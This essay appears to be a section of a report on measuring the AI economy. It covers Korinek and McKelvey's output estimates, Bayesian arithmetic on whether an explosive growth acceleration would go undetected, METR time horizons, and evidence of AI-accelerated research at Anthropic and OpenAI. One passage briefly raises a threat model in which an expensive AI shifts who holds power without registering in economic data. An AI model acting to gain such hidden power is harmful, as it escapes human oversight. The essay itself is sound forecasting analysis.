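Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to measure the output of the American AI sector directly. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute.) They build the estimate in four steps:

1. They start from projections of how much electricity AI data centers use, and combine them with the power draw of each type of chip to estimate how many hours the chips ran.
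2. They multiply those hours by the price of renting each type of chip. This gives spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
3. They assume that half of the computing goes to running models for users, which they call inference, and half to training and research.
4. They adjust for quality. For inference, they track the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token fell 97% a year, but answers became 2.2 times longer each year, so they put the effective fall at 94%, or about sixteenfold. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year.

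Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 16 times as much inference as the year before, so inference output grew about 39-fold a year. AI output, including inference and training, grew more than 2,000% in both 2024 and 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", as if all the data centers and laboratories were a separate economy that imported electricity and labor and exported AI services. In 2025, AI GDP was $251 billion at current prices, about the revenue of the US passenger airlines. In constant 2023 dollars it was $31 trillion, roughly as much as the whole American economy. The second figure is so large mostly because it values AI services at 2023 prices, which have since collapsed, so it cannot mean that AI was as useful as everything else Americans made.

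The result depends most on the assumption that better benchmark scores mean more economic value. If the true price of useful AI work fell by 50% a year instead of 94%, inference output in 2025 would have grown about 385%, a tenth of the published rate. If it fell by 25%, typical of the fastest declines that statistical agencies record, output would have grown about 220%. The equal split between inference and training rests on anecdotes. The method also assumes that AI companies' profit margins were stable. If margins shrank, some of the price fall might reflect that rather than more output.

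Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if the quality gains had passed directly into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They treat this as an upper bound and do not claim that official growth figures are far off today. The recorded figures are low partly because AI prices fall almost as fast as AI output grows, as happened with computer chips for decades.

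They think AI may turn out differently because it could replace workers. Once it does, buyers will compare its price with wages instead of with last year's models, the price may stop falling so fast, and growth in AI output could appear in GDP abruptly. This suggests watching for the price of a given quality of AI to level off while use keeps growing. Ramp's data show no sign of this yet, since the average token price its customers paid was still falling in autumn 2026.

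The measure is also limited as an early warning. AI output grew 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, so by this measure it did not accelerate.

### The traces that explosive growth would leave

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania observes that people who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. The case for market indicators is strongest for claims of explosive growth, because that much output needs chips, power, buildings and customers.

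If AI raised US growth from 2% to 10%, the extra output in the first year would be worth about $2.7 trillion. If AI companies collected only a tenth of that, their sales would rise by $270 billion in a year, more than Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of the size of the whole AI sector in 2025. Those sales would appear in customers' accounts and tax receipts, and within weeks in payment records.

Many signs of an acceleration should appear before the growth itself. In Potlogea and Ho's model, growth explodes because the economy keeps building more chips, and data centers take a year or more to plan and build. Investment and electricity generation have risen, but the output of data centers' customers has not clearly risen with them.

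Better software could make an acceleration harder to see in the data. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two thirds a year, then after a year a company can do three times as much AI work on the chips it already has, without new buildings. A laboratory could also keep a powerful model for itself, but it would have to sell something to pay for its chips unless investors or a government covered the full cost.

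The two sides are partly answering different questions. A normal GDP figure is strong evidence that the economy is not growing explosively now, but very weak evidence that AI is safe, because an AI that cost a million dollars a day could change who holds power without affecting any economic series.

Claims about the near future should be testable soon, just as Ramp's study of Sunday token use tested claims about autonomous agents. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone can check these forecasts within about a year, long before a productivity trend could confirm or refute them.

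### When a lack of signs is informative

How much a lack of signs proves depends on how likely the signs would be if an acceleration had begun. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 10% chance that one has begun, and that if none has, there is a 95% chance of seeing no sign (the other 5% are false alarms). After looking and finding nothing, the probability becomes:

new probability = (10% × chance of staying hidden) ÷ (10% × chance of staying hidden + 90% × 95%)

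When the data show no acceleration, a 10% probability that one is under way falls only to 8.6% if a real acceleration would go undetected 80% of the time. It falls to 2.3% if a real acceleration would go undetected 20% of the time.

The table estimates the chance that an acceleration would stay hidden in quarterly productivity data. It assumes noise of 3 points, growth that rises by its full amount on the first day, and a detection threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

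| Rise in trend growth | Chance of no sign after 1 year | New probability | Chance of no sign after 3 years | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 94% | 9.9% | 92% | 9.7% |
| 1 point | 84% | 8.9% | 69% | 7.4% |
| 1.7 points | 70% | 7.5% | 38% | 4.2% |
| 8 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A year of data with no visible acceleration is therefore almost no evidence against a one-point acceleration, but it is close to conclusive evidence against growth of 10% a year. It would be weaker evidence if the acceleration started gradually, followed a J-curve, or came with a fall in prices that the statistics missed, because the acceleration would then be more likely to go undetected.

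An extreme theory might hold that an acceleration never leaves a sign before it is too late. Finding no sign would then raise the theory's probability only from 10% to 10.5%, because false alarms sometimes occur when no acceleration is coming and none had occurred. The lack of signs therefore gives such a theory almost no support, and its defenders need other evidence. Kokotajlo's essay claims only that normal growth is weak evidence against an approaching point of no return, not that it is evidence for one.

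The same arithmetic applies to forecasters. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, argues that people who warn about 2027 should lose some credibility if the year passes quietly, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost had Hillary Clinton won in 2016, when he gave Donald Trump a real chance and others gave Trump 1%. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Christiano, who gives a one-in-three chance, and a sceptic, who gives 2%. A quiet year had a 67% chance under the first view and 98% under the second, so the weight on Christiano should fall from 50% to about 41%. A second quiet year after a second such forecast would lower it further.

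### AI progress as an earlier signal

If economic data are slow, an alternative is to measure AI itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

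*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A series that doubles about three times a year is far easier to read than productivity growth, because even a large error in one measurement is equivalent to only a few months of progress.

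However, the time horizon is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. The time horizon has also been a poor predictor of growth so far. Time horizons rose roughly 27-fold in 20 months, measured on changing sets of tasks, while yearly productivity growth stayed between 2.1% and 2.8%.

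METR gives reasons why a long time horizon does not mean that AI can take over jobs. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than staff who know it, the tasks cover only a few fields, and most real work has no automatic test of success. METR's new tests include some that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful.

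Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records of real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could do tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmark gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the benchmark's forecasts by about a year and a half, because it is only five doublings of task length. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be much worse for the forecasts.

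METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence of an acceleration. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

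Outsiders cannot check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The cause matters for the forecast because a speed-up from AI could reinforce itself, while one from spending should fade when the spending stops growing.

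Even this direct measure had a recognition lag, as METR published its estimate 13 months after the change it describes. That is much shorter than the four years or more forecasters took to recognize past shifts in productivity, but longer than Christiano's warning allows.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", but cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models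 to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate can change even if the models do not.

The gains from AI shrink at each step from activity to results. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own," 2026) that the agents' daily working time per researcher rose 11-fold. Yet OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on a capability index since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. At Anthropic, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the models improved about twice as fast. If AI developers lose that much of the gain between a worker's speed and the final result, the average company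 should expect to lose a good deal of it too.

A capability measure can also miss progress. In October or November, OpenAI began publishing how well its models predict unseen text before the later stages of training, a measure related to perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Progress in those years came mostly from the later stages of training, so someone watching only this measure would have concluded that AI had stalled.

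Whether faster research leads to faster growth depends on how quickly customers put the results to use. If research goes twice as fast and firms keep up, a given productivity gain arrives in half the time and adds twice as much to growth each year. But if firms take as long as before to reorganize, growth stays the same however good the models become, unless an AI can do the reorganizing itself or replace the firm. The models' weak results on work that needs judgment are the best available evidence of how close AI is to doing that.
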